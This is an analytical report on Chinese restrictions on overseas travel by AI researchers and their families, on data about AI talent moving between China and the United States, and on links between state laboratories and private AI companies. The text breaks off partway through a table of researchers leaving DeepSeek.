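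Meta had already paid for Manus, and Manus's investors had received their money, so undoing the sale took months. From the start of June, Meta blocked Manus staff from its internal data systems and barred its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. The founders looked into raising about $1 billion towards a buyback. Tencent, the venture firm HSG and other investors eventually bought the shares back from Meta, a person close to the deal told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

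The founders' release seems to have depended on the sale being cancelled. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), a Portuguese summary of another Financial Times report, described a plan in mid-August to lift the bans after the company had cancelled the acquisition. Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus launched version 2.0 of its agent. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, published on 8 October, cites an insider who said the restrictions on both men had ended. By late 2026, Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* also described the founders as "temporarily barred".

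Xiao's ban lasted between five and seven months. The government may have meant only to keep him available for questioning, but the ban also gave it leverage over the sale. Stefanie Kam, a researcher at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing had objected to the American buyer, not to Manus's business. On the day the newspaper reported the end of the bans, Manus announced more than $500 million in new funding at a valuation of $4 billion.

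The case of Xiao and Ji is a poor guide to what most AI researchers face. They were under investigation over a particular transaction and could travel again once investors had reversed it. An engineer who needs approval to travel because she is good at training models cannot have that requirement lifted by reversing a transaction.

### Prior approval at private firms

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun to restrict foreign travel by people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important, requiring them to get approval from "relevant authorities" before any trip overseas. The Straits Times reprint, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the employers. Officials had already informed some start-up founders, researchers and executives of the restrictions.

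Some engineers at private companies had been reporting their travel plans to the authorities for some time, without necessarily needing permission. The change to requiring approval matters because officials can then prevent a trip without refusing it. Someone who only has to report a trip can leave unless an official objects, but someone who needs approval can miss a conference because an office is slow to answer.

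The requirement also seems to apply to more destinations than the 2025 warnings, in which officials advised against travel to the United States and its allies. Bloomberg describes the approvals as applying to overseas travel in general and mentions no exempt countries.

The biggest change was in how officials chose whom to restrict. State-owned companies commonly hold the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials, so rank and employer largely decide who is covered. Bloomberg's sources said that the authorities were choosing people for the new list by how much each one mattered to the country, and not "just" by seniority or employer, which suggests that rank still counts. Even so, a 28-year-old who manages nobody but knows how to keep a large training run stable could be on the list when a vice-president for advertising at the same company is not.

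To choose people this way, officials need to know who does what inside a research team, which they cannot learn from job titles. They could ask the companies, as the Commerce Ministry reportedly did with rare-earth producers, or use the names on published papers. Bloomberg did not report which method they use.

A list based on individual importance could also still apply to people after they change jobs. High-Flyer, if it held an engineer's passport, would have no obvious reason to keep it after she resigned. But if a government agency had listed her because of what she knows, moving from DeepSeek to Alibaba would presumably not take her off the list. Leaving the industry might not either, at least until her knowledge was out of date.

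It remained unclear how widely the restrictions would apply, how senior a person had to be to be covered, and which roles officials might add. Bloomberg did not identify the agencies that were notifying people. It asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment, which suggests its reporters thought the ministry might be involved. The ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply.

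The report also warned that the companies might find it harder to recruit and keep people. An engineer who hopes to work abroad has to decide before she becomes important enough to need permission. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done well at attracting its AI talent back home, but that these trips home might now be "one way journeys".

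### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the restrictions now also covered direct relatives, such as spouses and children, of certain AI and chip executives whose work the government considered paramount to state security. These relatives needed approval from Beijing before going abroad, even for short trips. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* relays that agencies had recently begun to tell the people affected, including prominent start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. Two of Bloomberg's sources said several people had already been notified about family travel.

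This group may be smaller than the one in the May report. That report included researchers among those who needed approval, while the passages about relatives mention founders, company heads and executives. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list. They expected the government to add more people over time.

Rush Doshi, who directs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote on X that he was shocked by the restrictions. When someone asked him why, given that China already restricted travel by academics, he gave three reasons, according to HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*. The restrictions had become more institutionalized. They covered more people than before and, as far as he knew, extended to families for the first time. They also came while China was taking other steps to limit the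 flow of technology abroad.

The point about families is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's own article, which reports that the long-standing limits on professors, nuclear scientists and state-company executives also affect their families. Doshi may have been thinking only of private companies, or may not have known about the earlier cases. On Bloomberg's account, the government has applied an existing practice to a new group.

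His other reasons are stronger. Keeping a national list and notifying the people on it is more systematic than advising executives city by city, as officials did in 2025, but it is still far from a published rule with an appeals procedure. The Commerce Ministry proposed its new export controls on AI two and a half weeks after he wrote, which bears on his third reason.

The table lists the steps in the order journalists reported them. It leaves out the Manus bans, which came from an investigation into one sale.

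| Reported | Requirement | People covered | Imposed by | New at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (The Wall Street Journal) | Advice to avoid the US and its allies | Leading AI entrepreneurs, executives and researchers | Authorities in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang | Officials discourage trips by private-sector staff |
| February 2025 (The Wall Street Journal) | Reports before and after a trip | Executives who travel anyway | The same authorities | Officials learn whom travellers met |
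| March 2025 (The Information) | Passport safekeeping, with approval to leave | Key DeepSeek staff, especially in research | High-Flyer; the state's role is unclear | A private laboratory's owner holds passports |
| May 2026 (Bloomberg) | Prior approval for trips abroad | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Government agencies, unnamed | **Selection by a person's importance, not only by rank or employer** |
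| September 2026 (Bloomberg) | Prior approval for relatives' trips | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | Government agencies, unnamed | Relatives of private-sector staff need permission |

The limits may have tightened less steadily than the order of the reports suggests. The dates show when journalists learned of the limits, and officials may have introduced some of them much earlier. For example, the founder who cancelled a trip in 2024 was following instructions that no newspaper reported until 2025.

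### The reported motives

The Decoder lists four reasons that the Wall Street Journal's sources gave for the original advice. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential details of China's progress, that American companies would obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licences, that a foreign government would detain executives and use them in negotiations, and that skilled people would move abroad.

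The duty to report on foreign meetings is the measure most consistent with a fear of leaks. Officials can use the reports to identify who might have learned something, though this depends on the traveller's honesty. Restricting people by importance rather than rank is also consistent with that fear, because the people who know most about an unreleased model are not always the most senior. But travel limits can only reduce leaks, since an engineer can still explain a training method over a video call from Hangzhou.

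Fear of a foreign takeover explains the treatment of Manus and the screening of DeepSeek's investors. It explains the approval lists less well, since a founder can sell a company without travelling. Requiring approval for travel could still make it harder for a start-up to move its team abroad before a sale, as Manus did. Bloomberg reported that officials' fears of losing technology and talent grew after Meta bought Manus, but its sources said the travel limits were not necessarily linked to that case. The government has more direct ways to prevent takeovers. In late April 2026, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the NDRC and other agencies told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American money in new funding rounds unless they had clearance.

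Of the possible fears, detention abroad best matches the places covered by the 2025 advice. Asia Business Daily mentions the precedent of Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. An executive who avoids America and its allies is much less likely to be arrested this way. But this fear does not explain why someone should need permission to visit Moscow, as the 2026 requirement apparently implies. It could explain part of the family rule, because a foreign government could also put pressure on an executive by detaining a relative. Meng herself is the daughter of Huawei's founder.

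The family rule fits the fear of emigration better. A researcher whose husband and children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come back from a conference in Vancouver. Bloomberg did not report why the government included relatives, but HK01 cites a 2024 Microsoft offer as an example of how much families can matter. Microsoft offered to move 1,000 of its leading engineers in China to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Two people told Reuters that many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. If relatives also need permission to travel, it is harder for an engineer's family to emigrate together.

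DeepSeek's safekeeping of staff passports also fits this motive, and NDTV lists keeping key employees from leaving as one purpose of the practice. Walsh told Information Age that American companies were offering "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it was hardly surprising if China wanted to stop people from leaving.

The way the rules work suggests that the measures added in 2026 are meant more to keep knowledge and people in China than to protect travellers from arrest. Officials could have had several motives at once, but none of the four motives requires the laboratories to merge.

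### How much the sources establish

Dozens of online articles cover these restrictions, but very few contain new reporting. Business Standard and The Straits Times printed Bloomberg's text. Information Age added comments from Australian academics, but its account of the restrictions came from Bloomberg. HK01 republished Lianhe Zaobao's summary of the Bloomberg article. None of these articles independently confirms Bloomberg's report.

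Retelling also introduces errors. In May 2026, The Next Web cited Bloomberg as reporting that top researchers at private companies were being asked to surrender their passports to their employers. Bloomberg's text, as The Straits Times printed it, mentions passports only in connection with state-owned companies. The Next Web also dated the start of the controls at DeepSeek to "earlier this year", although The Information had described them in March 2025. Someone who read only The Next Web's version would think that Chinese AI companies in general were holding passports, which none of the five original reports established.

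The evidence is strongest for Manus. The Financial Times had three sources for the meeting and two for the ban, Lianhe Zaobao later had its own source on the lifting of the restrictions, and the government publicly ordered the parties to undo the sale. The evidence for the approval requirement at private companies comes only from Bloomberg, which reported it twice. The second article may draw on some of the same people as the first, so it adds less than a report from a rival newspaper would. The only source for the family rule is the September article. The Information reported on DeepSeek's passports, and Robison may have had separate sources.

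Still, the reports are probably right in outline. Over nineteen months, four competing news organizations described officials or employers trying to stop important people in AI from leaving China. Their accounts are consistent but not identical, and the restrictions they describe resemble controls that China has long applied in other fields. The sources' anonymity is also understandable, since someone who needs official permission to travel has good reason not to criticize the system under their own name. But the later reporters had presumably read the earlier articles, and some sources may have too. Agreement on the outline also does not confirm details such as which relatives need approval.

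The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg in May or September. Its silence is weak evidence about whether the story was true, because a ministry might ignore a faxed question either way.

A founder whom officials have told to request approval can describe that conversation reliably, but probably does not know how many other people have had one. Nobody has published the list or the number of people on it. The Next Web suggests that the number of people restricted was growing to "several thousand researchers", but gives no source. A list of fifty names might contain little more than founders and chief scientists, whereas a list of five thousand would include many ordinary researchers at the leading private laboratories.

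No one has published a refusal rate. If officials approve 95% of trips within a few days, the requirement is mostly paperwork that lets the government know who is going where. If they refuse half, or regularly answer after the conference has ended, it works much like an exit ban. Bloomberg's description of the rule as "not an outright ban" fits either case.

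## Researchers leaving China and researchers recruited back

How often trips are refused is unknown, but decent figures exist on how many Chinese-educated researchers work abroad. The best are in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026, five days before Bloomberg reported the limits on relatives.

### What Carnegie counted

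Ma and Yang studied people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a prestigious annual AI conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Authors list their career histories on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI tools and had people check the results, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). They could trace both undergraduate and graduate education for 10,280 researchers, according to the Korean news report *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* (Segye Ilbo).

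The study defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree, regardless of citizenship. Of the researchers with first degrees from China, 69 percent worked in China in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. The share working in the United States fell from 32 to 21 percent.

Ma and Yang think Chinese graduates find jobs more easily in a booming industry at home, and that tighter American visa rules keep many of them out of the United States. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài*, Kevin Xu, founder of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, gave The New York Times two more reasons: a job at DeepSeek now carries about as much prestige as one at OpenAI, and the Chinese government increasingly controls the movement of important AI staff.

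Travel controls can explain very little of the rise to 69 percent, because the papers are from 2025 and officials reportedly began requiring approval for trips in 2026. DeepSeek's passport rule came earlier, but it applied to key staff at a company of about 130 people.

The sample also leans towards universities. Nine of the ten institutions with the most researchers in 2025 were universities. Peking University ranked first, and Google was the only company. Doctoral students are counted because Carnegie kept the method of MacroPolo's earlier tracker, and *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* records the highest degree a person has earned or is still pursuing. An engineer at Alibaba who keeps large training runs going but rarely publishes may be missing from the sample, although the 2026 travel list reportedly covers people like her.

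### How more people can stay while the balance remains negative

Carnegie also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. China's net loss is compatible with the rise in the share who stay.

Ma and Yang compared where people took their first degree with where they worked. They did not count departures during 2025, so someone who left Beijing for Stanford in 2005 still counts as a loss to China. By this method, 1,847 people with Chinese first degrees worked in other countries and 118 people with first degrees from other countries worked in China, a net loss to China of 1,729.

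China could keep a much larger share of its graduates and still lose more researchers than it gains. With only 118 arrivals, it would have had to keep 98 percent of its 5,903 graduates in the sample to break even. The United States keeps 89 percent of its graduates and still has a large surplus, because 2,300 people with foreign first degrees work there and only 155 people with American first degrees work elsewhere.

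Chinese universities also educate a growing share of the field. Their graduates made up 57 percent of the sample in 2025, up from 46 percent in 2022. As a result, their share of researchers in the United States rose by four percentage points, even though a smaller proportion of them worked there.

### The ratio of 30 to 1

On 6 October 2026 The New York Times used the study to show that China struggles to recruit from abroad. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), the version published by The Straits Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* says that one researcher had made the "reverse move" from the United States to China. A reader could easily take this to mean that 30 researchers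 leave China for every one who returns.

The ratio compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China. In 2022 it was 46 to 1. Carnegie's percentages imply about 1,250 people in the first group in 2025 and about 40 in the second. For 2022, when the sample was much smaller, they imply about ten people in the second group, so a few people could have changed that year's ratio a lot.

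The ratio does not measure returns to China. Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate at Princeton, worked at OpenAI and joined Tencent in December 2025. By Carnegie's definitions, he would have been one of the 30 while he worked in America. After moving to Tencent, he would no longer be one of the 30, and he would not count as the one because his first degree is Chinese. He would be counted as a Chinese graduate working in China, the same as a classmate who had never left.

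Measuring returns requires following the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Because the group is small, the true share of returnees could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent, but even 18 percent would be far from a mass return.

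The Economist found more movement in its own analysis of NeurIPS authors. The rate of return from abroad rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. The Economist's analysis probably covers different people from Sheehan and Zhuang's. Sheehan and Zhuang started with a fixed group, some of whom had been settled in America for years, while a rate for 2025 can include younger people who went abroad later and returned straight after graduating.

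Data on other sciences also show that returning to China has become more common, but that most researchers who build careers in America stay. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the share is about 83 percent, according to SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford research brief.

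### Who pays and who chooses

China recruits from abroad through state programmes and through companies, and the two routes tend to lead to different employers.

The best-known state programme is the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. It offered overseas experts in strategic fields quick hiring and generous grants, according to Malay Mail's *Brains on the move* (2026). American investigators came to treat membership as a warning sign, and China stopped advertising the plan. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming, a programme overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had largely replaced it and did not publish the names of those it selected.

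Other schemes are more open. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of research, spends a growing share of its $8 billion annual budget on talent programmes, as Northrop and Lu report in *Why Trump’s cuts to scientific research are a big win for China*. Provinces, cities and universities also make their own offers.

| Route | Who pays | Who selects | Where the recruit works |
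|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Talents | Central government, often with money from the host | The host nominates and state-appointed reviewers choose | Mostly universities and state institutes |
| Qiming | Central government | A programme under the industry ministry | Not published |
| Grants for young scientists overseas | The science foundation, with money from the host | The foundation's reviewers | The university or institute that backed the application |
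| K visa | Nobody, since it is only permission to enter and stay | Visa officers | Wherever the holder finds work |
| Company offers | The company | The company | The company |

The K visa, which China introduced in October 2025, is for young foreigners in science and technology. It does not help Chinese citizens working in California, who need no visa to go home. It could eventually raise Carnegie's figure of 118, but it came too late to affect the 2025 sample much. Northrop and Lu write that the visa was controversial among young Chinese graduates, who did not want foreign competition for jobs.

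Experts recruited to China with state money do not always work for the state. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025) cites a headhunter in eastern China who said he specialized in a government-backed funding programme and recruited overseas experts for companies, including chip firms. A grant therefore shows that the government wanted the recipient in China, but not that the recipient works on a government project.

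Chinese companies recruit much as companies elsewhere do. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10 percent of its staff, Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter, booked a trip to Menlo Park, California, where Meta is based. Some of his Chinese clients let him promise pay that matched or exceeded Silicon Valley salaries, according to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*. ByteDance seeks outstanding doctoral students worldwide through its Top Seed programme, and Tencent advertises salaries with no fixed ceiling through its Qingyun programme, VietTimes reports. Candidates also negotiate over computing power and the freedom to choose their research.

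State institutes can rarely match the pay. VietTimes cites a physics and chemistry institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that offered young overseas recruits a starting salary of 750,000 yuan a year, a little over $100,000. It also offered 2 million yuan for housing and settling in, and between 3 and 9 million yuan to start a research group. The offer is attractive to a young professor, but a senior engineer at Google would probably have to take a large pay cut to accept it.

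American policy helps both kinds of recruiter. A 2023 study cited by Malay Mail found that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent after Washington began investigating suspected Chinese spies in research in 2018. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, based on interviews with founders, recruiters and researchers, describes a more selective movement between the two countries rather than a simple reversal.

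### Where the returnees went

Wu Yonghui joined Google in 2008, worked on search ranking and later became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, where he helped develop the Gemini models. In February 2025 he moved to ByteDance to run Seed, the division that trains the models behind Doubao.

Yao, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent, one of ByteDance's main rivals. Tencent made him its chief AI scientist when he was no older than 27. In July 2026, it merged two of its own large research divisions, one for language models and the other for images, video and sound, and put him in charge of the combined division.

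Tencent also hired others from abroad. According to VietTimes, Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google and OpenAI, joined in mid-2026 to lead research on models that handle images and sound. Pang Tianyu came from Sea AI Lab in Singapore in February 2026, but Chinese media reported in late November that he had left. Someone the state had assigned to a secret project presumably could not resign after nine months.

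Where returnees go matters more than how many there are in judging whether China has a national project. A consolidated effort would have reason to send valuable recruits to one institution, or at least to teams under one command. Wu and Yao instead run the model divisions of two companies that compete for the same customers. A merger would look much more likely if a single new institute hired nearly all of next year's returnees, even if half as many came back, but no more likely if the number doubled and they spread out as they do now.

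Still, these few cases are not a representative sample. Journalists write about famous people who take senior jobs at famous companies, so a list of returnees compiled from press reports will be full of ByteDance and Tencent hires regardless of where other returnees work. The government could also leave returnees at their companies for now and reassign them later. Wu and Yao's careers are good evidence that the state did not direct its most prominent returnees to a single laboratory when they arrived, but weaker evidence about a project that might start in 2027 or one that already employs less famous people.

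AI researchers who returned to state laboratories are harder to find in the news. The clearest case is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and became the founding director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He also took a post at Peking University, and such joint appointments are normal in China. He returned years before the recent travel limits.

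McCarthy and colleagues counted at least 85 scientists, including more than half a dozen AI experts, who left jobs in the United States for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions between the start of 2024 and September 2025. Many of these institutions are universities, most of them state-owned, and not laboratories devoted to one model. Malay Mail found at least 20 prominent scientists and engineers who had moved to China within about a year. One of them, Feng Gensheng, who studies cancer rather than AI, gave up a tenured post in California for Shenzhen Bay Laboratory.

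State institutes want people with AI skills. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that works on robotics, offers promising young recruits from overseas 8 to 10 million yuan for research and 1.5 million for living costs. Nobody seems to have published a list of those who accepted.

No official database of returnees exists, and Qiming conceals whom it selects, so a state laboratory could have hired dozens of younger engineers without attracting attention. It could not easily have hired a Google vice-president unnoticed, because if several people as senior as Wu had left American laboratories and not appeared at any Chinese company or university, their former colleagues would probably have noticed.

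### Keeping people in while calling others back

Bloomberg's sources said that officials choose people for the travel list whose knowledge makes them important to their companies, and this describes both Wu and Yao. It is not public whether either man is on the list, but anyone Tencent now tries to hire for a similar job has to consider that they could be put on it.

A Chinese engineer at Google might have an American green card, a husband who works at a hospital in San Jose and a daughter at school there. A few years ago she could have accepted a job in Shenzhen and flown back every other month. If she accepts now, she may need approval for each flight, and she could lose her green card if she is away too long. Her daughter might also need permission to leave after a summer visit, although it is unclear whether the family rule covers relatives with foreign passports or homes abroad. Although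 Allen Sun's clients can offer her more money, they cannot promise that officials will let her travel.

The travel limits are therefore likely to deter the most sought-after recruits more than junior ones. A new graduate who expects to spend years writing code for somebody else's project has little reason to think officials will notice her.

The Economist found some evidence of this effect among founders in December 2026. In its report, republished by Hindustan Times, several recent arrivals in Singapore cited reports of the restrictions on relatives as a reason for not going back to China. "It's suffocating there," one of them said. They did not claim that officials had refused them permission to travel. If their accounts were true and complete, news of the rule was enough to keep away people who may never have been on the list.

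They also had commercial reasons to be in Singapore. The Economist describes founders who want American investors, and a text-recognition company there whose bosses think it would be worth ten to fifteen times more in the United States than in China. In China, customers were reluctant to pay for AI subscriptions and competitors copied new products almost at once. Shares in Zhipu had fallen 85 percent from their high for the year. A founder who left because of a price war might still cite the family rule to a journalist, because it sounds better than a shortage of customers.

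Departures have also become less visible. Some firms combine Chinese and foreign founders in what The Economist calls "hybrid" structures. The text-recognition company is registered in Singapore, but contractors in Chengdu do most of its engineering. Other founders arrive abroad with only an idea, so they have no Chinese company that officials could stop them from moving. Travel limits also do little to stop people who leave before anyone considers them important.

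Microsoft's 2024 relocation offer suggests that most engineers do not need to be prevented from leaving China. Reuters, as relayed by HK01, reported that Microsoft made the offer because American controls on chips and models had cut off its engineers in China from some of the most advanced technology. The company considered closing Microsoft Research Asia, the laboratory where some of DeepSeek's executives once worked, but decided instead to move some of its best people abroad and opened laboratories in Vancouver, Singapore and Tokyo.

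About two-thirds of the 1,000 engineers who received the offer turned it down, well before the first reports of approval lists. The offer was a transfer with their existing employer, which should have been about the easiest way to emigrate. Officials could take the refusals as a sign that the travel limits are unnecessary, but they could also worry about the third who accepted, more than 300 engineers from a single company.

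Restricting researchers' travel can make it harder to recruit others, but this conflict is about as likely with a national project as without one. A government that merely protects several competing companies wants to keep their secrets in China and bring them more talented people, as would a government assembling one laboratory. The two might differ in their willingness to deter recruits. If officials already had the people they needed for a single project, they could accept frightening off new recruits, whereas ByteDance and Tencent have to keep hiring.

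Chinese companies were still trying to recruit researchers from abroad in late 2026. Tian joined Tencent around the time of Bloomberg's first report on the approval requirement, though he may have agreed to go earlier. On 30 November, two months after the report on families, the Chinese technology publication 36Kr wrote that Alibaba was recruiting more senior AI staff in North America, according to VietTimes. If those jobs are in China, Alibaba must expect enough people to accept the risk of travel limits. The jobs may instead be in North America, which could let the company hire people without asking them to return to China.

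It is too early to see the effect in the data. Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, told The New York Times that most Chinese researchers now in America had decided years ago to study or work there. The same delay applies to China's travel limits. In next year's conference data, a researcher who turned down a job in Hangzhou in October 2026 because of her children would look the same as one who never received an offer.

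## Secondments to state laboratories and job moves between rival companies

Most of the well-known returnees joined companies, but they could still work for the state, because China has several ordinary arrangements under which one person serves both a company and a state institution. Thousands of people take part in these arrangements, and anyone looking for researchers the government has reassigned would first have to exclude them.

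### Serving two institutions

Secondment (借调) is the arrangement that most resembles mobilization. A seconded engineer works temporarily for another organization, but her own employer keeps her contract and expects her back. In a joint appointment (双聘), an engineer holds two posts at once, one of which may take only a few days a month.

Universities often start joint appointments because they want teachers from industry. In 2025 eight government departments issued national measures on these appointments, and universities wrote their own versions. Under South China Agricultural University's 2025 rules on part-time teachers from industry, each college recruits openly and signs an agreement with the person it picks, who must already have a job elsewhere. An Alibaba engineer who took such a post would gain a title at a public university while Alibaba continued to direct her main work.

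State key laboratories, which are research groups with a special government designation, are easier to misread because many of them are inside companies. *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) identified 469, of which companies ran 184. A company normally applies to the science ministry to have an existing research department designated, which takes about two years. The ministry sets broad policy and inspects the laboratory, while the company appoints the director, provides most of the funding and manages the daily work.

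The 2012 rules for these company laboratories also bring in outsiders. The director should usually be someone not employed by the company, and must spend at least eight months a year at the laboratory. No more than a third of the academic committee, which oversees the research direction, may come from the company. In addition to 50 to 150 permanent staff, the laboratories have "mobile" staff, such as visiting scholars, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. The rules therefore allow a professor from a public university to run a laboratory inside a private company, with a dozen visitors from state institutes working there. The government was reorganizing the system when Weinstein and colleagues wrote, so the details may have changed since.

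Senior scientists often hold several posts at once, even without a national AI project. Weinstein and colleagues mention Li Shushen, who directed a state key laboratory for semiconductors while president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Junior people also move between companies and research institutions. DeepSeek's early team included students still enrolled at leading universities, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025). The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trains postdoctoral researchers jointly with companies, according to an article on the programme by three of its staff.

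In November 2024, Huawei and Guangming Laboratory, which the Guangdong provincial government approved, opened a joint institute in Shenzhen to develop software for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The institute advertises for engineers on a Shanghai university's careers site, which would be less necessary if the state laboratory could order engineers to join.

### What the state laboratories train

**Peng Cheng Laboratory** in Shenzhen is the state laboratory most involved in other organizations' models. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set it up in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a short profile by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Its computing system, the "Cloud Brain", helped Huawei and Baidu train large language models. More recently, the laboratory has used it to run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. This does not require help from DeepSeek's staff, because anyone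 can download the model.

MERICS counts around 410 scientists at Peng Cheng in fields that it considers likely to serve military programmes. It describes something closer to a shared facility than a secret state project, since Huawei and Baidu each ended up with their own model, though the laboratory's large computing system and military ties would make it a natural home for a secret training project if the state wanted one. Peng Cheng also shares people with universities. A joint recruitment notice with Peking University's Shenzhen graduate school invites scholars to apply to both.

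Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, the Intern series, and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing other developers' models. It has built safety tests, including one that covers whether models help with biological and chemical weapons. Its staff therefore regularly have reason to deal with the companies whose models they evaluate.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also trains models. In 2023, its model that could pick out objects in images from visual cues attracted attention at a Beijing technology forum, according to China Daily's *China accelerating development of large language models* (2023). GovAI's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study of 26 early Chinese models, stresses how much government, industry and universities worked together on them.

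Zhongguancun Laboratory, also in Beijing, is known mainly for research on network and information security. Its role, if any, in training large models is not publicly clear, so the lack of news about company engineers working there is not very informative.

These laboratories also have different sponsors, whose aims sometimes differ. According to Lin, Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions, rather than national security, as the reason for its investments. So an engineer whom Alibaba lent to a laboratory in Shenzhen might be helping Shenzhen get ahead of Shanghai.

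### Has anyone been ordered to move?

Four web searches, two of them in Chinese, turned up no credible report that the government had assigned staff from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or another leading private laboratory to a state laboratory. A search this shallow would probably have found a large transfer covered by newspapers, but could easily have missed a staff notice or a post on Chinese social media.

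The closest thing to a lead on secondments to state laboratories is a remark in Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push* that Zhejiang Lab, a government-funded laboratory in DeepSeek's home province, "may be connected" to DeepSeek. The connection could be a shared research project or a former employee, and the article describes no transfer of staff. Huawei stationed chip engineers at DeepSeek for an extended period, according to The Information, as relayed by Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), but that arrangement was between two companies.

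Chinese technology reporters follow the industry closely enough to report a single infrastructure specialist's move from ByteDance to Tencent. If thirty researchers had left three companies for Peng Cheng Laboratory in one month, these reporters would probably have heard about it, but censors might have blocked a story about state research. Censors would find it much harder to keep rumours from reaching foreign correspondents, though foreign correspondents have fewer contacts among ordinary engineers.

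The silence therefore counts for something against a large transfer that has already happened, but for very little against the secondment of five people.

### Tsinghua's companies

Anyone who treated every overlap between state and company staff as a warning would have raised the alarm in 2019, when Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, spun the company now called Z.ai out of his university laboratory. Tsinghua is a public university and hosts 13 state key laboratories, the most of any institution that Weinstein and colleagues examined.

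In 2018 the government cleared the way for researchers at universities and state institutes to start companies and sell their technology, according to Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap*. Tang used this new freedom, and funded part of the new company with income from a data-analysis platform whose clients included Google and IBM. By the middle of 2025 Z.ai had raised around $1.25 billion from large technology companies, private investors and state-backed funds.

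Yang Zhilin, one of Tang's students, worked with him on machine-learning algorithms at Tsinghua and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Yang returned to help with Tang's research and during that time decided to start his own company, which became Moonshot. Two other former Tsinghua researchers founded AI model companies in Shanghai.

Z.ai and Moonshot sell rival models and have separate investors, even though a diagram of these connections would look like a single programme, with one public university linked to several leading laboratories and state money in most of them. The connections show how Tang's students learned the trade and why ideas spread quickly between their companies, but not who decides what either company trains next.

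These ties might make a merger easier, though. Tang and Yang already know how the other works, and if officials ordered Z.ai and Moonshot to cooperate, the two teams would need less time to adjust to each other than, say, engineers from Google and OpenAI would. Because the ties are so old, only a change in them, such as the two teams starting to share a training schedule, would be a useful sign of a national project.

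### Who left DeepSeek and Qwen

Chinese laboratories have been losing important people to each other and to start-ups, whereas managers of a consolidated project would try to keep a team together until the model was finished. The table draws on press reports and leaves out many lesser-known researchers.

| Researcher | Left | Next job | Relayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | Xiaomi, November 2025, leading its MiMo models | VietTimes |
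| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | ByteDance, April 2026, leading a team on agents | VietTimes |
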